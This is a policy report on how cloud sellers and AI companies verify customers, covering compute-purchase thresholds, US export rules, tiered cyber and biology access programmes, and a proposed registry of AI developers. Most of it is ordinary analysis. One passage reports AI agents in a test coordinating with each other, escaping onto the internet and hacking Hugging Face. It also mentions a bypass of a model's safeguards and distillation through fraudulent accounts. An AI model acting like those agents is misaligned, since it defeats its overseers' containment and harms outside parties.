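Suppose the developer buys a quarter of the computing from each of four sellers. Each seller sees a bill of about $35 million and 2.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well below New York's. The developer could train for a week with the first seller, save the unfinished model and continue with the second, so it would not need to connect the four sets of chips.

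Bank customers have used the same trick. American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split up their deposits. Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime. Egan and Heim expected developers to try it too, and wanted sellers to share information to recognise a customer buying from several of them.

To do that, the sellers need to know that they have the same customer. A legal name may not be enough, because the developer could place each order through a different subsidiary with its own LEI. The sellers would need one identifier for the whole group, such as the LEI of the ultimate parent, which many LEI records do not give.

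Somebody also has to add up each customer's purchases across sellers. US antitrust law may restrict what competing cloud companies can share about their customers, so Egan and Heim asked the government for guidance. The sellers could instead report to a government office that adds up the purchases. If each seller reported every customer above 10^25 operations, a developer who wanted to reach 10^26 without appearing in any report would have to split the work among at least ten sellers.

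A shared identifier would not help against a developer that ordered through companies it did not own. Sellers would also have nothing to report about a developer that trained on its own chips. Heim and colleagues wanted companies that supply their own computing power to follow the same rules. This makes sense because some of the largest AI developers are also cloud companies.

### What American rules require

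In October 2023 President Biden ordered the US Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a highly capable model. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. The rule would not have covered American customers, although Heim and colleagues wanted sellers to check those working at frontier scale too.

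The outgoing administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule in the same month as the revocation. The rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that sorted countries into tiers. The industry and several allies protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The US government took the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not import an advanced American chip could therefore still rent the same chip in a Malaysian data centre.

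The government narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the sender knows that the centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A company counts as based there if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. A data centre that starts to serve such customers later needs a licence then. The rule also formally withdraws the diffusion rule.

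Chip exporters and data centres must now carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on indirect ownership. US export law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so they can't protect themselves by not asking. An identity registry would help because the rule depends on where a company and its parent are headquartered.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. A data centre would have to decide whether a Chinese retailer was really using the chips for this. It could see how many chips the retailer used and perhaps how they behaved, but it might have to take the retailer's word for the rest.

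The threshold for "significant" is much lower than New York's. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it is 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across data centres that work together as one. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The chip in the example above has a total of 16,000 if it reaches its top speed with 16-bit numbers, so 750 of them meet the threshold. Those 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations.

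The rule therefore covers much smaller customers than New York's law does, but it is meant to establish which country they belong to, so it does not help identify an American start-up that rents 100,000 chips in Texas.

Data centres that already served the affected companies have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, and the public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to consider commenting on the threshold and the method for counting linked data centres.

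In June 2026, US Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a lighter measure, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. Reporting would be voluntary, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). A seller would have little reason to report a suspicious customer who was profitable.

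### Barred buyers and approved buyers

Chip sellers can already check some customers against an official list. The best known is the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a special licence from the US government to receive American technology. For many of them, the government refuses the licence by default. Unlike with a licence register, a company's absence from the Entity List is a good sign, but a weak one, because most companies in the world are absent.

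The list's restrictions have generally not covered unlisted subsidiaries of listed companies. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that extended them to companies at least half owned by a listed one, but it suspended the rule that November. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, finding that an unlisted customer has a listed parent is a strong warning to the seller but does not automatically bar the sale. If the suspension ends as planned, the seller will need to know who owns each foreign customer before it can rely on a search of the list.

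Approved-buyer schemes are closer to the registers that crypto firms use. Under the Validated End-User programme, a foreign company applies to the US government to receive certain controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. A committee from several departments examines the company. If the committee approves, the government publishes the company's name, the goods it may receive and the approved sites. A supplier can check all three and get a written assurance from the company before the first shipment. The US Commerce Department opened the programme to data centres in October 2024.

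This list works as a licence register, though a very narrow one. Its entries resemble those in ESMA's file, but they cover goods and sites instead of services and countries. The government can also remove companies, and it published a set of removals alongside the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024). A supplier using an old copy of the list might ship to a company that had lost its approval.

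A similar scheme covers firms that design or package advanced chips. A factory that receives an order for such a chip must presume that it is a restricted AI chip. One way to overcome this presumption is for the designer to be on the bureau's approved list. Firms apply to the bureau to join the list, and the same kind of committee decides, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explained in an April rule. This is also a register of approved customers, since designers are the factory's customers, although they buy manufacturing rather than computing power. The November rule made approval more valuable by narrowing the alternatives for some unapproved designers.

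In these schemes the committee assesses whether goods will end up with the wrong people. It does not examine how a company trains or tests its models. A cloud company that found its customer on an approved list would learn that the US government trusted the customer with chips, which is useful, but it would learn little about the customer's AI.

The US government sometimes also examines how a buyer checks its own customers. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed how the bureau reviews applications to export some AI chips to China. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the review includes the buyer's know-your-customer procedures, because weak procedures could let unauthorised people use the chips remotely.

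### When the buyer is not the user

A lookup may reveal little about who uses the chips, as a recent case in South-East Asia shows. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that bought Nvidia's AI chips, sold remote access to Chinese companies. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cited a New York Times report that a related company, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre for the Chinese technology group Alibaba.

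On 23 November 2026 the US government put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies on the Entity List. It cited a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the listing does not establish that they did so. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026) reported that investigations in the United States and Singapore were continuing.

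If a chip seller had looked up Speedmatrix a year earlier, the company register would have confirmed that it was a real Malaysian company. Good ownership records would also have led the seller to Megaspeed, which wholly owns Speedmatrix (Faisal, 2026, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*). They would not have led to Alibaba, because ownership records don't list customers. To learn about Alibaba, the seller would have had to ask who was going to rent the chips, which is the subletting question on Egan and Heim's list, and then verify the answer.

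Ownership records would have helped more with Apex Enterprise Solutions, another of the seven. It is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

US authorities opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list. Megaspeed did not appear on the public Entity List until 17 months later. In the meantime, another seller searching the Entity List would not have found Megaspeed, and Nvidia's conclusion was private.

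There may also have been no offence for a lookup to find. Before November 2026, renting chips to a Chinese company was not generally an export under the government's opinions. However, the new rule includes claims about the legality of earlier arrangements, and Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable.

Even after the listing, accounts differed on where one of the companies, PT Megaspeed International, was. Bot Mutiny puts it in Malaysia. Malaysia's trade ministry said only two of the seven, Speedmatrix and MSFusion, were listed there, and Faisal includes Indonesia among the countries involved. "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian limited company. The disagreement mattered because Malaysia was about to advise every data-centre operator in the country not to serve the seven companies. A registration number or an LEI next to each name would have settled the question.

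### Cost, privacy and lost business

Cloud companies have several reasons to resist customer checks, starting with cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022, but they argue that their own scheme would affect only a few customers of a few large sellers. The expense would be small at frontier scale, where even a $100,000 investigation would add less than 0.1% to a $139 million order.

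The cost of an investigation matters more under the November rule. At $2 an hour, 750 chips cost about $1.1 million a month, so the same investigation would cost nearly a tenth of the first month's bill. Sellers would presumably run cheaper checks on customers of that size, and a registry that covered the routine questions would help most with them.

Customers may also object on privacy grounds, since an AI developer's code and data are among its most valuable secrets. Egan and Heim answer that the seller needs only its existing billing records and the customer's identity. This is convincing for the code, but the amount of computing power a developer buys is also sensitive, and the seller may be a competitor. Google, for example, sells computing power to Anthropic and trains its own models. A developer might reasonably prefer that sellers report these figures to a government office rather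 than to each other. The home addresses and identity numbers of the developer's owners would also need protection.

The third objection is that foreign customers will go elsewhere. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese use of American cloud services because they thought it would reduce American companies' market share and encourage China to rely on its own chips. They preferred to check the largest users and cut off the dangerous ones. Heim and colleagues added that AI work could move to countries with weaker rules unless other governments joined in, and that American sellers might find it harder to win foreign governments as customers.

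The November rule partly addresses this by tying customer checks to the use of American chips. A Malaysian cloud company that uses them has to check its customers just as an American company's data centre in Malaysia does, so a Chinese customer can't avoid the checks by switching between the two. It could still switch to a cloud company that uses Chinese chips.

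## How do AI companies decide who may use their most capable models?

Most customers of an AI company pay to use a finished model rather than renting chips, and for ordinary work the company needs to know little about them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are stricter about cyber security and biology, because the same answer can help a defender or an attacker. For example, a model that finds a security flaw in a hospital's network could help the hospital fix it or help a criminal break in.

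The companies make their models refuse many requests of this kind and relax the restrictions for customers who pass a check. Sometimes the underlying model is the same for everyone. Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* explains that Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards for vetted users.

Approval can greatly affect what a customer can do with a model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as writing code that exploits several software flaws in a row. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires the higher of OpenAI's two levels of approval, completed 95% of them. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5%, or 2% for customers with the lower level of approval, which OpenAI intends for more routine defensive work.

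### Who may apply

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two. Google DeepMind's Fairwind Program has a single level of access to Google's cyber model.

| Programme | Who may apply | What approval is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work, such as analysing malware |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits |
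| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adult individuals | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on some general models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses | Advanced security tests, with access to GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Google: Fairwind | Organisations, through their Google Cloud account team | Finding and fixing flaws, and some authorised attack simulations |

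The newest models can have tighter rules. Daybreak Blue does not reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, and Daybreak Red customers need separate approval for the specialised GPT-6 Cyber. Google started with governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms. It had more than 650 partners when it launched Fairwind in September, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026).

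In biology, individuals have fewer options. According to OpenAI's *Request access*, the company offers organisations looser safeguards on its general models and considers "eligible institutions" for its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind. Anthropic said in *Expanding support for scientists* that its Fable models would keep blocking professional questions about biology and drug development. Researchers in those fields had to use its Opus models while Anthropic built an access programme with the US government. Liu reports that Anthropic announced a Life Sciences Verification Program along with Mythos 5.1.

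### Checking the person

A person who applies to Anthropic needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* rules out photocopies and digital IDs. Someone who had used SingPass to prove their identity to a vLEI issuer would therefore have to prove it again with a physical document.

These documents show who the applicant is, but not whether the applicant may act for a company. Anthropic therefore requires an owner or administrator of the organisation's account to apply, using the organisation's email domain if it has one. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI asks for verifiable proof of the applicant's affiliation and authority.

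A company register could not replace the passport check, because it has no photographs to compare with the selfie. It might list the directors, but the applicant is more likely to be a security manager. A vLEI could replace the check on authority, since it ties a named person to a role in a company. It could also replace the passport check if the AI company trusted the issuer's check of that person.

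### Checking the organisation

Anthropic asks an organisation for its legal name, address and business registration number. With a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), Anthropic could look up all three in a registry, and an applicant with a recently checked record would have little else to enter.

The rest of the check on an organisation covers how well it protects its access. For Red Team Access, a company must attest that it runs background checks, controls the devices its staff use and has logins that resist phishing. Anthropic can enforce some of its security rules through the account settings, but it can't use them to verify that an employer ran a background check on a tester. A registry could list independent security certificates, although these would cover only some of the requirements.

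Google says it conducts its own background checks, looking at an applicant's security history and "record of ethical operations". An official register might show that an applicant had been penalised or had a licence revoked, but someone at Google would still have to decide how much that mattered.

### Checking the purpose

Anthropic already uses registries to check what a security firm does. A firm that tests other companies' defences can qualify for Red Team Access with any one of these, in its own name:

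- a listing as an organisation that may assign numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws
- full membership of FIRST, an international forum of security teams
- a recent credit in CVE for finding a flaw
- a testing accreditation, such as CREST

Anthropic tells applicants that a link to a public registry or certification directory speeds up the review, while a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. The name on the evidence must also match the applicant's. An identifier shared by all these directories would help reviewers check the match, which is also why GLEIF wanted LEIs on every list of crypto firms.

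An accredited firm can still attack a system without permission, so Anthropic requires in-house and government testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the target has approved each test in advance. A registry of organisations could not replace this confirmation, because each permission covers only one test of one system.

The same limit applies to OpenAI's biology programme, which requires research to be consistent with the institution's mission. An official list could confirm that a university does research, but not what a particular laboratory will ask the model. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its identity and purpose checks will not prevent all misuse, and it keeps other safeguards in place after approval.

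### The 24,000 fraudulent accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the companies wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. None of the three had publicly responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and Anthropic did not include the underlying records in its statement.

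These figures work out at about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. Anyone reviewing the accounts one at a time could easily have missed the pattern. Anthropic says it linked the accounts to the three companies through technical records and, in some cases, information from other firms.

Anthropic did not say how many of the accounts had passed an identity check, so the case can't show how often such checks fail. In response, the company tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said people most commonly exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. A registry would help more with universities, which are easy to find on an official list, than with start-ups, which may be only a few weeks old, or independent security researchers, who may have no organisation to look up.

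When Anthropic made the accusation, it did not sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. But its lists of what organisations should have ready for verification do not mention owners, so it would have to identify them some other way, and LEI records seldom name a parent company.

If every organisation had to match a registry entry, it would be much harder to open 24,000 accounts in the names of invented organisations. The match would not stop a genuine company from passing its access to someone else, as Megaspeed allegedly did with Nvidia's chips. All three AI companies restrict such sharing in their cyber programmes, but they have to detect it from how customers use the models.

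### One customer, several applications

None of the three companies lists another's approval among the proofs it accepts. Liu had already enrolled in OpenAI's cyber programme but still had to go through Anthropic's application. The companies do share some warnings. Anthropic said in February that it was giving other AI companies technical signs of the fraudulent accounts.

Suppose a hospital wants to use AI to defend its network and study genetic data. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. But if the hospital has a Claude account for its staff and a Claude Console account for its programmers, it must apply twice, because Anthropic treats them as separate organisations. At OpenAI, one cyber approval covers both ChatGPT and the platform for programmers. To join Google's programme, the hospital must be a Google Cloud customer and contact its Cloud account team.

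The genetic research requires another application to OpenAI. The company asks about the hospital's misconduct policies, its controls against misuse by insiders and who is responsible for them. The hospital must also report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. That brings the total to at least four applications. A reusable credential would let the hospital skip only the parts about its identity.

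A university faces a further problem. Its legal name covers thousands of staff and students, so proof that it exists is very weak evidence about the laboratory that wants access. For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI expects an institution to name someone accountable for safety and to limit access to people with an approved need. A large university may find this harder to organise than a small institute.

A small security firm may have to submit the most paperwork. If it has none of the four proofs above, Anthropic asks for a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A start-up that opened six months ago would fail the first requirement, but it could still qualify if it had just been credited with finding a flaw.

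Anthropic's approval then covers only the firm's own systems and independent research. To work for clients, the firm needs a second approval from Anthropic for each service it offers, which takes about a week. OpenAI instead allows approved customers to test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but forbids them to give clients access. A firm may therefore need an extra approval from Anthropic for a job that requires none from OpenAI.

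### Refusals and withdrawals

Anthropic lets a rejected applicant try again after seven days. If an applicant for a higher tier qualifies for a lower one, Anthropic grants the lower tier while the review continues. By contrast, in August OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals for verification, and its support staff could not overturn or explain a result.

OpenAI also withdrew some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue that summer after it found a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

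Both companies keep wide powers over customers they have approved. OpenAI's terms for cyber access allow it to suspend a customer at its sole discretion, without a refund. A customer breaches those terms if it fails to report a material change in its details. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Crypto firms can see a withdrawn licence in ESMA's file, but OpenAI might never find out that a security firm applying for access had lost Anthropic's approval.

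### The US government's part

The US government takes part in some of these decisions. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the government. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cited a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that the government would have to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber models. A White House official denied that the government approves AI releases and said companies participate voluntarily.

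The US government had already shown that it could cut off customers' access to AI models. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. The order was so difficult to apply that Anthropic suspended access for everyone, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. Access returned after weeks of negotiations.

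Anthropic would have needed to know each user's nationality to follow the order precisely, but it had no general passport check. Better company records would not have helped, since an American company can employ people from anywhere.

### Objections and replies

The most common complaint is that the programmes shut out legitimate users. Leicht's *Cut off* describes how security start-ups and allied governments found a short list of American corporations when Anthropic announced its first Mythos partners in April. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders still faced high refusal rates. OpenAI also acknowledges, in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

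The companies have answered mainly by admitting more people. Anthropic now accepts individuals for Defense Access and has a route for small testing firms. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits for work on open-source security. Google lets any Cloud customer use its code-repair tool with publicly available models. These changes help defensive work, but independent researchers can't apply for the higher tiers at Anthropic or OpenAI, however skilled they are. Individuals can have some of the best evidence of skill, such as being credited with finding a serious flaw, as easily as firms can.

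Anthropic says that its contractor, Persona, holds the passport images and selfies, and that it does not train models on them. By default, approved customers must also let Anthropic retain data from their use of the models so that it can look for misuse. A hospital may mind this more than the passport check if its security logs contain patient details. Some customers are exempt, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

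Critics also object to private companies choosing who gets access. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024), Mozilla warned that developers could favour research that suited their priorities or threatened their business less. In June, RUSI asked who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse a rejected applicant has. Anthropic has since published fairly specific criteria for Red Team Access. OpenAI's are vaguer and include an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a five-person firm would struggle to prove.

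RUSI proposes shared standards for access, partly because a company with only its own rules has to negotiate with the government alone. Common rules on evidence and appeals would also help applicants more than a registry could, because a registry can resolve disputes about a firm's identity, but not about whether it deserves access.

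## What would a registry for AI developers and compute buyers record?

A registry can confirm a company's identity and legal status only if it has an entry for that company. Most AI registries that researchers have proposed would list models instead of companies.

### Models, reports or companies

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that governments register models above a threshold slightly higher than GPT-4. Developers would confidentially give a secure government office each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. It would be illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model, so customers would ask for proof of registration. A developer that deceived the office would at least lose its registration.

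The proposal assumes that honest developers will register and that officials will notice those who don't. For that, officials need another source of information about unregistered models, perhaps the company that rented out the chips.

A year later, Hadfield also helped write a much more detailed version, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024). It would have developers register a model before its public release and confirm or update the entry twice a year. Hadfield and her coauthors left out licensing because they thought safety tests were too immature to enforce. Nearly everything in the registry would stay confidential, but anyone could look up whether a developer had registered a particular model.

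A customer who found no registration for a model would have trouble telling whether the developer had broken the law or the model was too small to need registering, because the details that would settle the question are confidential. McKernon and colleagues expect large customers to demand a guarantee from the developer.

A registry of models comes too late to help a seller of computing power, because a developer rents the chips before the model exists. It could also miss models that never leave the company, if developers had to register them only before public release. Narayan recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents with their usual safeguards off. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, which such a rule would not have covered. They found a way to communicate, got onto the internet together and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that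 hosts AI models.

Narayan proposes sharing New York's reports through a financial-regulation platform to address such dangers. The state's AI office, DIGIT, could pass on incident reports and summaries of developers' risk assessments for models they use internally, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Narayan argues that this would need no new legislation.

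State financial regulators have been building a network to share information about their supervision of companies, according to Dodd Frank Update. Their State Examination System lets examiners from different states work together on the same company. Regulators could use a similar confidential channel to warn California about an accident reported in New York, but a cloud company could not use it.

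The same regulators also have something closer to a registry in NMLS, the system that handles many state licences for financial companies other than banks. Orrick's *RegFi Episode 64* discusses its role. A money transmitter has one company record in NMLS and a separate licence for each state, and each state makes its own licensing decision. AI developers could have records with the same structure.

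*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should regulate large developers rather than particular models or uses. A registry of companies also fits that argument. The paper is about regulation in general, but focusing on companies makes sense for sellers too, because the company signs the contract, pays the bill and still exists after it replaces its model.

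### One company's entry

Quillmere AI Ltd is an invented company that trains models and rents chips. On 1 February 2027, its entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal name | Quillmere AI Ltd | Anyone |
| Trading name | Quillmere | Anyone |
| LEI | 0000EXAMPLEAI0000197, due for renewal on 3 November 2027 | Anyone |
| Company register and number | Abu Dhabi, 0012345 | Anyone |
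| Parent | Quillmere Holdings Ltd, which owns 100% | Anyone |
| Controlling owners | Two people, with 40% and 30% of the parent | Sellers, with Quillmere's consent |
| Authorised contacts | Head of infrastructure and general counsel | Job titles: anyone. Names and phone numbers: sellers, with consent |
| Role: developer | Yes | Anyone |
| Role: large compute buyer | Yes | Sellers, with consent |
| History | Changed its name from Fernhill Compute Ltd on 11 January 2027 | Anyone |

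Regulators would see the whole entry.

The registry would have to get the owners' names from Quillmere or from a government filing, since LEI records don't include them. It could use the 25% threshold that Egan and Heim suggested, but it should also name anyone who controls the company with a smaller stake, for example through shares with extra votes.

New York's list will leave out contact details, but the registry could forward a seller's message to the contact without revealing the address.

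The legal status needs a table of its own, because it differs from place to place. Anyone could see all of it:

| Jurisdiction or rule | Authority | Status | Date | Expiry or next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | DIGIT | Filed, not examined | 18 December 2026 | 18 December 2028 |
| California | Office of Emergency Services | Covered, no public list | Checked 15 January 2027 | 15 April 2027 |
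| Massachusetts | None | No regime exists | Checked 15 January 2027 | 15 April 2027 |
| US approval to receive chips in Abu Dhabi | Bureau of Industry and Security | Revoked | 20 January 2027 | None |
| United Arab Emirates | Not known | Not checked | None | 15 April 2027 |

### Why a "licensed" box would mislead

If the registry replaced that second table with a single box for whether the company has a licence, Quillmere would be marked "no", as would a developer that had ignored New York's law and a university that the law exempts. A month earlier, someone might have marked Quillmere "yes" because it was approved to receive chips, although nobody had examined its models.

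American federal policy would be just as hard to record in the box. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that an executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for frontier developers and ruled out compulsory licensing before release. The same month, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get export licences for its Mythos and Fable models. By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) was describing a "de facto" licensing system. The government had not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

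A more useful field would take one of these values:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Licensed | An authority examined the company and permitted a stated activity |
| Registered | An authority made limited checks |
| Filed, not examined | An authority has the company's statement but has not checked it |
| Audited | An approved outside auditor examined the company |
| Complies through another regime | The company follows an equivalent federal standard instead |
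| Covered, no public list | The law applies, but the authority publishes no names |
| Below threshold | The company is too small for the rule |
| Exempt | The law excludes this kind of organisation |
| No regime exists | There is no law under which the company could apply or file |
| Suspended, revoked or expired | The company had a status and has lost it, at least for now |
| Not checked | The registry has not looked |

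No American state could yet list a developer as "audited" in a registry. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety* (2026) describes a proposal that would add independent, state-licensed audits and might limit the computing power AI companies use. If the proposal passes, the registry entry should record who the auditor was and what the audit covered.

A developer can also comply with a state's law while the state's own records show little evidence of it. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois let developers meet some duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards. Unless the registry records this form of compliance separately, a compliant developer might look delinquent.

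A "below threshold" entry needs an expiry date. New York's threshold uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so an entry that is correct on 31 December can be wrong the next day. The entry should also name the threshold, because a company can fall below the revenue threshold and still have trained a frontier model. Such a company belongs to the lower of the two tiers described by the law firm Davis Polk and still has to report safety incidents. No authority certifies that a company is below the threshold, so this status will usually be the company's own claim, and the registry should label it as self-reported.

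The status "no regime exists" can also go out of date without the company doing anything. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers three state laws, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. If Massachusetts passed its bill, the registry would have to recheck every company with that status in the state.

Some statuses apply to a model, not to the company that developed it. According to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, the US government issued its June order against Anthropic's Fable 5 after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials, not after a systematic evaluation. Listing Anthropic as suspended would have been wrong, because its other models were still available.

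### Who should hold the records?

The registry's operator could copy all the official records into one database or search them each time someone asks. A single database is quick and gives every answer in the same format, but copies go out of date, as ESMA's weekly file does. A live search gives the latest official answer, but it works only where the authority publishes records a computer can read, and New York might publish only a web page of names.

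A small central index would be a reasonable compromise. For each company, it would store the LEI, links to the official records, and the company's status when last checked, with the time of that check. A seller could rely on the index for a routine order and follow the links for a large one. McKernon and colleagues want national registries to use compatible formats and perhaps to recognise each other's registrations, which would make the index easier to build.

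They also want governments to run the registries themselves. They point to credit-rating agencies, whose ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, and to Boeing, where investigators found shortcomings in the safety certification that the US aviation regulator had delegated to the company. They add that officials would learn about AI by doing the work. These are good reasons for governments to make their own safety judgements, but they matter less for an index that only copies others' judgements.

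Foreign companies might not trust a government index, and the host government could see from its search logs who was about to do business with whom. An industry group could probably start an index sooner, as TRISA did with its Travel Rule directory. But the group's members would be competitors, and some of them sell computing power to their rivals.

A non-profit like GLEIF, overseen by public authorities from many countries, seems the best operator for the index. Each authority would remain responsible for its own statuses. Setting up such a body would also be the slowest choice, since GLEIF was founded six years after the crisis that prompted it.

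### Public search or signed credential

McKernon and colleagues suggest a public search, digital certificates for registered developers, and a logo that developers could display. A signed credential is much harder to fake than a logo, which anyone can copy. It also lets a company prove a fact to a single seller when the company has a good reason to keep that fact private. But a company that has lost its licence will not volunteer a credential showing the loss, so the public search has to include lost licences and other bad news.

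### Who pays?

New York will charge the developers that file. Charging listed companies is simple, but if the operator's income depends on the number of entries, it has a reason to keep doubtful companies listed. Fees also give companies a reason to drop out when they can. More than a third of all legal entity identifiers (LEIs) have lapsed, although cost is probably only one reason.

Sellers could pay instead, because the index would save them work. A 0.01% fee on the $139 million training run in the earlier example would bring in $13,900. The operator would then depend on a few very large orders each year, and its income would fall if developers moved to their own chips.

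Taxpayers could fund the index, but the funding might be too small. Third Way argues that the $15 million budget of CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, is too small to assess model safety reliably. An index would cost less than testing models, but someone would still have to update it daily.

### Mistakes and appeals

If an entry is wrong, the party that made the mistake should be liable for it. Quillmere would be liable for false statements about its owners, and New York already penalises false filings. DIGIT would be liable for errors in the New York status, and the index's operator for copying that status wrongly or failing to fix a reported error. The law would probably need to cap the operator's liability, because a dispute over one large order could bankrupt a small non-profit.

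Sellers and customers would need protection too. Hadfield and colleagues propose banning the use of unregistered models, and McKernon and colleagues propose fining businesses that use them. An honest developer could then lose customers because its entry was missing, and customers could be fined after relying on a false entry. A business that kept a dated copy of its search result should not be penalised because the registry was wrong, but this protection should cover only the fact it looked up. A cloud company that found a valid filing would still be at fault if it ignored evidence that the buyer was reselling access to a sanctioned firm.

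Anyone should be able to report an error, as they can with an LEI record. The operator could correct a copying mistake itself. If the status was disputed, the operator would mark the entry as disputed and refer it to the authority, since the power to overrule DIGIT would unintentionally make the operator a regulator. Quillmere would appeal to the same authority, and then to a court if the law allowed it.

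Appeals matter most when a change of status has automatic effects. Under Hadfield and colleagues' plan, removing a model from the register would make it illegal to use, so all its customers would have to stop at once. If their software followed the registry automatically, a hasty decision could cut off thousands of businesses within minutes. A company should therefore get notice and a hearing before it loses its status, except in an emergency. An emergency suspension should state the reason and the date it will end unless renewed.

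If a company successfully appeals a suspension, the registry should mark the suspension as overturned but keep it in the company's history. Some compute sellers will have saved the earlier lookup result and will need to see why it changed.

### Hiding how much computing power a company has

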